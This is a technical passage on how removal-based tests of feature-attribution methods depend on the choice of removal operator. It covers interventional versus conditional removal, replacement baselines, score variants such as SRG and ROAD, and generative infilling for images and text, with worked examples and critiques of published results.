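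Frye and colleagues found a similar link between conditional removal and retraining. They trained a forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions. The accuracy that each question added, averaged over the subsets, matched its conditional Shapley value for the original forest. They explain the match by showing that if a model's predictions equal the true probabilities, conditional removal gives the true probability of the label given the remaining features. But then any two models that have learned the data perfectly get the same scores, so the scores don't show how either one works, which is close to the complaint against remove and retrain.

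### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is right in general, and they give one case for each. Their co-authors include Lundberg, who had defined SHAP with conditional expectations.

The first example is a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional Shapley values.

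This is a deletion test with the average as the replacement value. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly that feature's interventional score. The interventional ranking was therefore certain to do at least as well as any other. The case shows that interventional scores suit someone who wants to know how changing the form will change the output of the bank's formula. It is less clear that they suit a real applicant, who may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

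In the second case, from biology, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value. Conditional values spread the credit across a correlated group, which is useful to a biologist, who does not care which gene in the group the Lasso picked.

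Chen and colleagues found that interventional scores for an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, also recovered more of the genes than interventional scores for the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So even when the aim is to learn about the data, it may be easier to train a more suitable model and explain that one. They consider interventional scores the better choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model.

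Other researchers have looked beyond these two options. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how the features cause one another to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. In the duplicated-feature example, b would get credit if changing b in the world also changed a, but not if b were only a copy. The method therefore requires knowing which of these is true. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value into parts so that one explanation can cover both the model and the dependencies in the data. The question was still open in 2026, when *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) set out both variants and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argued that measuring importance requires "causal context".

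### Two deletion tests, two verdicts

A tester, like the designer of an attribution method, must choose between interventional and conditional removal. In the earlier example, f(a, b) = a with a = b = 1, interventional removal of a alone lowers the output by 0.5, and removal of b alone lowers it by 0. With conditional removal, the output doesn't drop in either case, because the remaining feature determines the removed one. The table gives the infidelity of two attributions, computed from these drops.

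| Attribution | Interventional test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| a = 0.25, b = 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The first attribution scores higher on the interventional test, and the second scores higher on the conditional test. Each is a correct answer to a different question, and each test gives a lower score to the attribution that answers the other question.

The interventional deletion curve falls at the first step if a is deleted first and at the second if b is deleted first, so it shows which feature the model uses. The conditional curve is 1, 1, 0.5 in either order, so an attribution that gave all the credit to b, which the model does not use, would get a perfect score. A conditional deletion test is therefore a weak test of whether an attribution identifies the features a model uses, at least when those features have close substitutes in the data,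 as most pixels in a photograph do.

Conditional removal also creates interactions that the model does not have. The model f(a, b) = a is linear, so under interventional removal one list of scores can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. With conditional removal, taking out either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, but taking out both lowers it by 0.5. The function max(a, b) has the same pattern, so no list of scores can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n in either case.

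Interventional tests, by contrast, measure the model being explained, but their results can depend on behaviour that training did not constrain, as with the outlier detector. This risk is greatest for flexible models with strongly dependent features, as in most image and language models. Such models also let a developer deliberately deceive the test by changing how a classifier treats spliced inputs without changing its decisions on real ones. Conditional tests avoid these problems but need a second model, such as an image or text generator, to supply plausible values, and any errors in that model affect the score.

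Chen and colleagues suggest looking for independent features to describe the input, because both kinds of removal then give the same result. In the example, one could replace a and b with their average and their difference. The difference is always zero in the data, so the average gets the full 0.5 under either rule. However, the explanation no longer shows which of the two columns the program reads.

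## How the choice of replacement decides which attribution method wins

A tester who uses interventional removal still has to choose what to insert. That choice can decide which attribution method scores best, even for a model as simple as f = 3x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 4), the output is 7, and the table shows how far it drops when the tester replaces one feature.

| Replacement values | Drop for x₁ | Drop for x₂ |
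|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 3 | 4 |
| The features' means, 0 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

x₂ should rank first if the replacement values are zeros, but x₁ should rank first if they are the means. Both rankings are correct, because x₂ adds more to the output than x₁ does, but most of what x₂ adds is also there for a typical input.

Leave-one-out and integrated gradients give scores of (3, 4) with zeros and (3, 1) with the means, so each version wins the test that uses the same replacement values. Gradient times input gives (3, 4) in both cases and wins with zeros. The plain gradient, (3, 1), wins with the means, but only because these means happen to suit it. With means of 0.9 and 0, the drops would be 0.3 and 4, and the gradient would rank the inputs in the wrong order.

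Replacing feature i of a linear model with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The best ranking for a deletion test orders the features by this product. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give this product as the feature's score when they use the same r, so the test favours methods that remove features the same way it does.

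### Zeros and noise

*Back to the Baseline* states two propositions of this kind for linear models. The first, which is correct, is that if the test replaces deleted features with zeros, then gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the features in the best possible order for deletion.

According to the second, the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if the test adds random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, to each removed feature. This is wrong as stated. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output by half that weight on average. In a deletion test, a lower output is better, so the best order starts with the smallest weight, the reverse of the gradient's order. In the example, adding noise to x₂ first gives average outputs of 7, 7.5 and 9, while starting with x₁ gives 7, 8.5 and 9. The proof reaches the right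 sum but then applies an inequality in the wrong direction. If the noise averaged zero, the average output would never change and all orders would tie.

The gradient suits a test that adds noise if the test measures only the size of the change in output. Adding Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to one feature moves a linear model's output by about 0.8σ|wᵢ| on average, so the features with the largest absolute weights change the output most.

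Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, 2022) found the same split with a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the lowest-scoring features of 100 inputs and measured the absolute change in the prediction, which should be small if those features are unimportant. When they replaced those features with zeros, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

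Their explanation, which resembles Yeh and colleagues' result for infidelity, is that each of eight attribution methods is a linear approximation fitted to its own kind of change in the input. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: however accurate an approximation is for one set of changes, its error on some other set is at least the worst-case error of the best possible linear model.

That bound is zero for a linear model, so the theorem doesn't explain the disagreement in the opening example. In that example, (3, 1) lists the weights and (3, 4) lists the weights times the inputs, so the two attributions contain the same information about the model, but their ranking still reverses when the replacement changes.

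### Eleven replacements for one network

Nobody can work out the best ranking for a large image network so easily, but the instability is easy to observe. The main experiment in *Back to the Baseline* computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers tried 11 replacements:

- zero, a random colour, the dataset's average or median colour, or the photograph's own average colour
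- uniform or Gaussian noise
- the removed pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- two kinds of scrambling that break the image into waves and mix up either their strengths or their positions

The deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one replacement to another. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer tested with nine replacements.

Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet-50 and somewhat less steady on the transformer. The researchers do not count this in insertion's favour, because they attribute the steady rankings to insertion's bias, described earlier, towards methods that quickly bring the image back into distribution. They measured how far each altered image was from the training data by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score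 came from images far out of distribution by this measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

The comparison is probably too favorable to deletion. Every deletion curve starts from the whole photograph, where the output is highest, so much of the area under the curve lies near the start and is nearly the same for every method. The differences between methods can arise later, when more of the image is missing and it is further from the training data.

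### A replacement image made for the model

The same researchers say a replacement should remove information and keep the image in distribution. They measure removal by how far the network's class scores fall as the replacement spreads over the image. None of the fixed replacements did both well. Those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data.

Some of this trade-off may come from the measure. Class scores can fall because information is gone or because the image is now unlike the training images, so a replacement that only makes the image unusual is also scored as removing information.

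The researchers avoided this problem with a simpler check, in which they gave a ResNet-50 images that consisted entirely of the replacement. For most of the eight replacements they tried, the network confidently predicted some class, even though the images look empty to a person.

They therefore propose computing an empty image for each network. A network's last layer turns a list of internal values into class scores by multiplying them by weights and adding a fixed offset for each class. If all the internal values are zero, the input has no influence on the class scores and only the offsets remain. The method searches for an image that comes as close to this as possible. It describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength r and a phase φ (its position), fixes the strengths at their average over the dataset, and adjusts only the phases:

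φ* = arg min ‖h(image with strengths r and phases φ)‖²

where h gives the values that enter the last layer. Fixing the strengths makes the result look more like a natural photograph. The images for nine networks looked very different from each other, which supports the idea that no single replacement is neutral for every model.

Each network has one such image, used for every photograph. The researchers wanted a single image because a filling that adapts to the photograph can recreate the evidence it was meant to remove, such as the snow behind a husky. In their measurements, the new image removed more information than the fixed replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

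The improvement in removal is partly built in, because the search pushes the class scores towards the bare offsets and the measure rewards low class scores. Part of a neutral image may also not be neutral. In a half-deleted photograph, pieces of the neutral image sit next to pieces of the original, and the network may respond to the edges between them. The researchers concede that the search may not find the best image. They also have no independent way to check whether the new ranking of attribution methods is more accurate than the old ones.

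### Subtracting one removal order from the other

Another approach is to keep the ordinary replacements and change the score. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, show that the usual scores can disagree badly. The table gives their rankings of three attribution methods, first with patches from random training images as the replacement and then with content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

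| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patches | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training patches | Least relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first twice and last twice. Changing only the replacement or only the removal order is enough to move it between first and last place.

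To compare removal operators, they introduce the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score. They remove patches in random order, track the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and take the area under the curve. In the earlier three-feature deletion example, this score is 0.49, the average over random rankings. A high score means that the model still recognises the image with pieces missing, which they take as a sign that its outputs are reliable. The choice of replacement affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the patches' shape. Replacing patches using the diffusion model gave the highest scores.

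*Back to the Baseline* takes a steep fall in the output to mean that removal was effective, while Blücher and colleagues, using almost the same measurement, take it to mean that the operator is unreliable. Either could be right in a given case, because neither score separates the effect of losing information from the effect of an out-of-distribution input.

Blücher and colleagues then measure how far an attribution improves on random order. Let MIF be the area under the most-relevant-first deletion curve and LIF the area under the least-relevant-first curve. The two improvements, and their sum, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), are:

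MRG = R-OMS − MIF

LRG = LIF − R-OMS

SRG = MRG + LRG = LIF − MIF

For the ranking A, B, C in the three-feature example, the improvements are about 0.12 and 0.11, and their sum, the SRG, is 0.23. This is the familiar gap between the two areas, but deriving it from the two improvements gives a reason for using it. Since the areas lie between 0 and 1, MRG can be at most R-OMS and LRG at most 1 − R-OMS. If random removal already ruins the prediction and R-OMS is 0.1, even a perfect ranking can improve on it by only 0.1 when the most influential features are removed first. Removing the least influential features first allows an improvement of up to 0.9. The two limits always add up to 1, so the maximum SRG is the same for every operator.

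The test used 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 set-ups, covering every combination of five replacements, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most influential features first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least influential first produced 23. SRG produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0110 for MRG, 0.0128 for LRG and 0.0005 for SRG.

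The rankings are likely steadier because the sum gives more weight to whichever test separates the methods more clearly. The gaps between methods grew with R-OMS when the most influential features were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it when the least influential were removed first (−0.92). Cancelling R-OMS cannot explain the steadier rankings, because subtracting the same number from every method's score never changes their order.

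*Back to the Baseline* repeated the comparison with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods, and the SRG rankings still depended on the replacement. The researchers suggest that the earlier replacements included none that remove information strongly. They also compared twice as many methods, which gives more chances for two similar ones to swap places. SRG seems to reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it. Even full agreement would not prove a ranking correct, because different replacements can share a fault, such as favouring scattered heat maps.

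### Settings chosen to favour a method

If the ranking depends on the settings, someone can search for settings that make a chosen method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They listed options that are common in published tests: three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a blur), and whether to normalise the attribution scores. These give 18 combinations, few enough to try them all, and they looked for the one that most improved one method's deletion score relative to the others.

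The table shows their results for a collection of chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, and they are comparable only within a row because the settings differ between rows.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (default) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method wins under some replacement, and a reader who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect this. For handwritten digits, switching the replacement from uniform noise to a blur moved LRP from last place to first.

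They had less success with ImageNet photographs, where the gradient stayed ahead under every combination they selected. Settings chosen to favour SHAP narrowed the gradient's lead from about 3% to less than 1%. Changing the settings can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one, so a large gap under one setting is still some evidence for the leading method.

To guard against this, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. They call this average the Mean Resilience Rank. On a scale where lower is better, LRP averaged 0.29 over the four datasets, SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. But under the default settings, the gradient had ranked first on three of the four. The average ranks varied widely (SHAP's standard deviation was 0.31), so the difference between LRP and SHAP means little.

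The average also depends on which settings and rival methods are on the list. They acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. Running every combination also takes a lot of computation, especially for large images.

### Beating random words under two operators

The same problem occurs in text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests whether the words an attribution ranks highest preserve a language model's prediction better than random words do. It keeps the top 20% of the tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, filtered to remove words that would give away the label (retrieval infill).

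The test takes three steps. The first is to compute the share of the prediction that survives:

(score with the kept words − score for empty text) / (score for the full text − score for empty text)

In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 positive. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and empty text gives 0.50, so the share is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. The second step repeats this for 50 random sets of words of the same size, under the same operator. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the attribution beats. The third step computes a p-value:

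p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1)

Basu and Chakraborty describe a win rate of 92%, or 46 sets out of 50, as strong faithfulness. But if the other four sets do at least as well as the attribution, p is 5/51, or about 0.10. For p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the attribution must beat at least 49 of the 50. A result from one sentence is weak evidence, and their main results average the win rate over 500 texts per dataset.

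They applied the test to seven language models, four English datasets and two kinds of attribution, one from gradients and one from the model's attention weights. The operator sometimes decided which attribution won. For Llama 3.2 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rates were:

| Operator | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Retrieval infill | 42.6% | 83.4% |

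Such large gaps were unusual. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap between attention's win rates under deletion and infill was 1.7 percentage points. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts and infill on long film reviews, so a tester cannot correct for the operator by subtracting a fixed amount.

Comparing attributions with random sets also shows which ones do worse than chance. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English results had win rates below 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful". Some, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, are too close to 50% for that label to fit, and only two are below 40%. Still, an ordinary deletion score would not have shown that any of the 18 were no better than random words.

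Basu and Chakraborty argue that comparing an attribution's chosen words with random words under the same operator cancels the effects of out-of-distribution inputs. As with masks on photographs, this works only if both altered inputs are equally far out of distribution, but a random selection might leave "a" and "movie", while an attribution might keep two neighbouring words that form a normal phrase. The comparison probably removes much of the problem but not all of it.

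### Matching the operator or reporting several

One policy is to use the same removal operator in the attribution method and the test. To measure how much this helps, Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four replacements and tested each version with all four. The matching version scored best or within 0.002 of the best in every test, and the worst mismatch lowered SRG by about 0.07.

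Shapley values could still beat other methods without matching the test's replacement, however. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values with the same filling scored 0.47, and Shapley values that used the average colour scored 0.40. The best method of any other kind, LRP, scored 0.35. They find this reassuring because the Shapley values won even at a disadvantage. But every version of the Shapley value measures the effect of removing patches, as the test does, which put methods like LRP at a larger disadvantage.

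Matching makes sense when the purpose of the explanation determines the removal operator, as when an engineer wants to know how a model handles blank fields. It works less well as a general rule for comparing methods. If each method gets its own matching test, both (3, 4) and (3, 1) score perfectly in the opening example, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Matching also can't be applied to the plain gradient, which has no removal operator.

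The other policy, which Basu and Chakraborty recommend, is to report several operators. This makes it harder to hide a convenient choice, and agreement between operators is informative. Møller and colleagues, for example, scored three methods on the network ConvNeXt by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
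| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order with all three replacements, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with a blur. Ra-NEM was trained on all three, so a fourth would be a better test of whether its lead extends to other replacements.

Disagreement between replacements is harder to handle because averaging the ranks can hide it. In the opening example, (3, 4) and (3, 1) tie on average, although each is exactly right for one replacement and wrong for the other. A replacement that is unsuitable for a model can also lower the average. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with an unknown-word token in inputs to GPT-2, an older language model, attention's win rate fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. They left that replacement out of their main tests because it produced degenerate outputs.

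A tester can combine the two policies by choosing the main operator from the question the explanation has to answer, before seeing any scores, and then reporting the others as a check. If the methods rank the same under all of them, the choice of replacement matters little for that comparison. If the ranking changes, the result from the main operator still answers the original question, but it doesn't support a claim that one method is more faithful in general.

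## Filling removed regions with generated content

Filling a removed region with zeros, noise or an average colour ignores the rest of the image. A generative model can instead fill the region with content that fits the surroundings, which makes conditional removal possible for photographs and text.

### Filling holes in photographs

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) use a generator to estimate the classifier's average output over everything that could plausibly have filled a region. Their attribution method, FIDO, assigns each pixel a probability of being kept. It draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the masked pixels with generated content, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. It searches for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when everything else is replaced. They also tried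 searching for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, but this produced more artefacts. They suspect that this second goal is too easy to reach, because a filling can lower the correct class's score by raising that of any of the other 999 classes, much as an adversarial attack does.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls realistic filling a "constructive answer" to unrealistic masks, but treats FIDO as a borderline case that generates altered images instead of scoring features. FIDO's final probabilities do rank pixels, though, and Chang and colleagues used that ranking in a deletion test on 1,533 photographs. They filled the removed pixels with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a detector of fakes. The version of FIDO that used the same GAN needed the fewest pixels removed to lower the class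 score. Chang and colleagues concede that using the same GAN may have helped it. Versions with two other context-based fillings also beat those with a blur, noise or the average colour, so the shared GAN cannot explain the whole advantage.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainter, a network that fills holes in pictures, to occlusion, LIME and a third method. One photograph shows why they used it. A classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391, but greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The drop was smaller when the inpainter filled in the background instead.

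They also covered the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and counted how often a classifier still named the species.

| Filling | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainter | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that the inpainter removes the evidence better than a blur or grey does, because it lowers accuracy more. Noise lowers accuracy further still, but a patch of noise leaves the bird's outline visible, so low accuracy alone does not show that the evidence is gone.

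### What the shape of a mask gives away

The outline of a masked region can reveal the class even when every pixel inside it has been removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test masks it. In remove and retrain, the new network can learn to infer the side from the position of the masked region. Its accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good attribution a poor score.

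The paper measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. A network trained only on the masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. The leak is most serious for tests that retrain the network, because a fixed network has not learned what the masks mean. Missingness bias shows, however, that fixed networks can still respond to a mask's shape.

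The proposed remedy, noisy linear imputation, hides the mask without a generator. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If one direct neighbour has a brightness of 160 and the other seven neighbours have 100, the missing pixel gets 460/6 + 400/12 = 110. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values are also unknown, and the computer solves all the equations together. Adding a little random noise then makes the averages harder to recognise.

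With a fixed replacement value, the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first rankings of eight attribution methods had a correlation of about zero. Linear imputation raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining also had little effect on the rankings once linear imputation was used. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for most-relevant-first removal and 0.94 for least-relevant-first removal. The resulting test, remove and debias (ROAD), therefore omits retraining. It took 33 seconds to test one attribution method, compared with about 65 minutes for remove and retrain.

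Some of this agreement may come from removing too little information. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging neighbours restores scattered pixels quite accurately. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, warn that interpolation can produce consistent rankings while information about the class remains. Their alternative copies the replacement pixels from an adversarial version of the same input. It gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 set-ups, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for filling with zeros.

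Adversarial pixels add evidence against the right class rather than removing evidence for it. Hsieh and colleagues argue that their method is less biased because random rankings score about the same in both removal orders. But the reverse of a random ranking is another random ranking, so the average difference between the two orders is zero for every removal operator. A smaller difference in their experiments indicates less variation, not less bias.

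### The snow behind the husky

The main objection to generated fillings is that they can restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies mostly by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so the test removes a patch of it. The generator fills the hole with more snow to match the surrounding pixels, and the faithful attribution gets a poor score because the classifier's output hardly changes.

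Removing all the snow may not solve this, because the dog is still there and most photographs of huskies may show snow. Say the classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 on snow and 0.2 on grass, and the generator produces snow in 80% of its fillings. The average output is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The drop is only 0.14, although replacing the snow with grass lowers the output by 0.7. If a red collar raises the output by 0.3 and the generator restores it in only 10% of its fillings, removing the collar lowers the output by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 on average. The test would rank the collar above the snow because the collar is harder to predict.

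As with any conditional removal, the drop of 0.14 measures how much the snow adds once the dog is known, not how much the classifier uses the snow.

In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's pictures, the sliding patch covered part of a freight car, and the inpainter completed the car. They also took 50 photographs of birds, kept the bird in each, and had the inpainter replace everything else, which is the kind of filling FIDO relies on. The inpainter copied feathers and beaks into the background. Agarwal and Nguyen blame its training, which did not prepare it to invent a background from an object alone. Any test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and fills in the rest could likewise credit the attribution with evidence that the generator added.

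### Words that are easy to guess

In text, the generator is often a masked language model such as BERT, which learned to predict missing words from the words around them. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, examined input marginalization, an attribution method that replaces one word with BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's output f over them:

average output = Σ_w p(w | the other words) × f(the text with w)

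A word's score compares this average with the original output. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. The original text therefore makes up 97.9% of the average, and the average can differ from the original output by at most 0.021, however much the classifier relies on the word. The method converts outputs to log odds, which can magnify small changes near 0 or 1, but the scores of highly predictable words such as "hot" and "air" in "hot air balloons" still stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer.

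Such words are common. Across three datasets, BERT's top guess was the original word 49%, 60% and 65% of the time.

The method's inventors reported that it beat leave-one-out on a deletion test that, like the method itself, filled gaps with BERT. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a version of leave-one-out that deletes the word. The table gives the area under each deletion curve, where lower is better.

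| Texts | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best on the test that uses the same removal operator. Only one of the six comparisons with retraining showed a statistically significant difference. It favoured leave-one-out, but one significant result in six comparisons is weak evidence.

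BERT fillings did help LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. The improvement was small but appeared in every retraining test. A likely reason is that LIME's deletions lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points, while deleting one word lowered it by only 1 to 5, so the fillings had more lost accuracy to restore. However, plausible words do not always disturb a model less. Hase and colleagues found that averaging over generated tokens disturbed models more than mask tokens did.

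### Rewriting a text until the prediction changes

BERT at least has a mask token. Autoregressive language models, which write text one token at a time, usually learn without one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, therefore train a separate language model as an editor. Its training examples consist of a text with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, the text's label, and the original text to reconstruct. The test then takes four steps:

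1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest.
2. Give the editor the masked text and the label that the tested model considered second most likely.
3. Run the tested model on the editor's version.
4. If the prediction has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

An attribution does well if the prediction changes after little masking.

To see whether the edited texts looked familiar, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh flagged any text that the tested model found less probable than 99% of the original sentences. They used Gemma-2b, a small language model, in a version trained to follow instructions. For film reviews altered according to three attributions, the flagged shares were:

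| Replacement | Flagged as OOD |
|---|---|
| Editors | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% |

With Gemma fine-tuned for the classification task, no replacement method had more than 2.3% of its texts flagged. The paper interprets this as resilience to damaged text, but it could also mean that fine-tuning had made the model's text probabilities poor at detecting such text.

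Unlike an ordinary filling method, the editors are given the label that their edit is supposed to produce. Suppose the review is "This film was good" and an attribution wrongly ranks "was" first. The editor can replace "was" with "wasn't", which changes the prediction even though "was" contributed nothing to the original positive prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model.

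Their random control helps here because masking random tokens gives the editor similar chances to add new evidence. On film reviews, with one editor and the fine-tuned Gemma, the test masked an average of 44.6% of the tokens when the order was random, 33.5% when tokens were ranked by gradient size, and 45.7% when they were ranked by integrated gradients. For news articles and the instruction-tuned Gemma, no attribution consistently beat random order.

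### Steering the filling away from the predicted class

Zhu and colleagues try to prevent a generator from restoring the evidence by working against the predicted class directly. Their test, Faithfulness Under the Distribution (FUD), uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. For each mask, FUD does the following:

1. Keep the highest-ranked pixels and replace the others with noise.
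2. Move the picture a small step towards more probable pictures.
3. Reset the kept pixels to their original values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and during the last 5% of the steps also push the picture away from the originally predicted class y.

The basic update in step 2 is

x_new = x + c∇log P(x) + √(2c) ε

where P(x) is the probability of the picture among natural images, c is the step size and ε is fresh noise. The diffusion model supplies an estimate of ∇log P(x). In the last 5% of the steps, FUD replaces this gradient with

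∇log P(x) − ∇log P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the classifier's probability for y. The second term starts late because a classifier's gradients are unreliable while the picture is mostly noise. FUD tracks the classifier's confidence as it removes pixels, least relevant first.

Zhu and colleagues ran an out-of-distribution detector on the filled images and reported its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random filled image as more unusual than a random ordinary photograph. An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

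| Test | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images are much harder to detect than ordinary insertion and deletion images. On ResNet-50, however, ROAD's simple averages achieve most of the same improvement, while FUD takes about four seconds per image.

The curves also became smoother. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of points on a curve and equals 1 if the later point is always lower. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, τ rose from 0.22 to 0.69, and it rose for all eleven attribution methods on both networks. But τ doesn't depend on the size of each change, so small fluctuations after the output has almost reached zero count as much as large ones. A larger mask also lets the anti-class term alter more pixels, which could make the confidence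 fall steadily under any ranking, so a random ranking would have been a useful control.

The filled pictures also stay very close to the originals, which Zhu and colleagues count as a sign of quality. After they removed half the pixels using integrated gradients, the filled pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.948 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 34 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Agarwal and Nguyen treat similarity to the original as a failure, because a photograph without its bird should look different. Their reading makes more sense for a removal test. If the generator can restore the missing pixels almost exactly, the classifier still has the information they contained, so high confidence does not show that those pixels were unimportant.

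The anti-class term has the opposite fault. It stops the generator adding evidence for y, but it also rewards evidence against y. The combined gradient points towards images with a high P(x)/P(y | x), so if two fillings are equally natural, one that the classifier gives a 0.001 probability of y gets 100 times the weight of one that it gives a probability of 0.1. The paper's method section takes this gradient from the model under test, which makes the filling resemble an adversarial attack on that model, but its experimental set-up lists a separate classifier for guidance.

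One of FUD's experiments suggests the anti-class term matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues measured how well the classifier's confidence tracked the share of features kept. The measure stayed flat until the term began, then climbed sharply. But the last steps also clear the remaining noise from the picture, so only a run without the term could separate the two effects.

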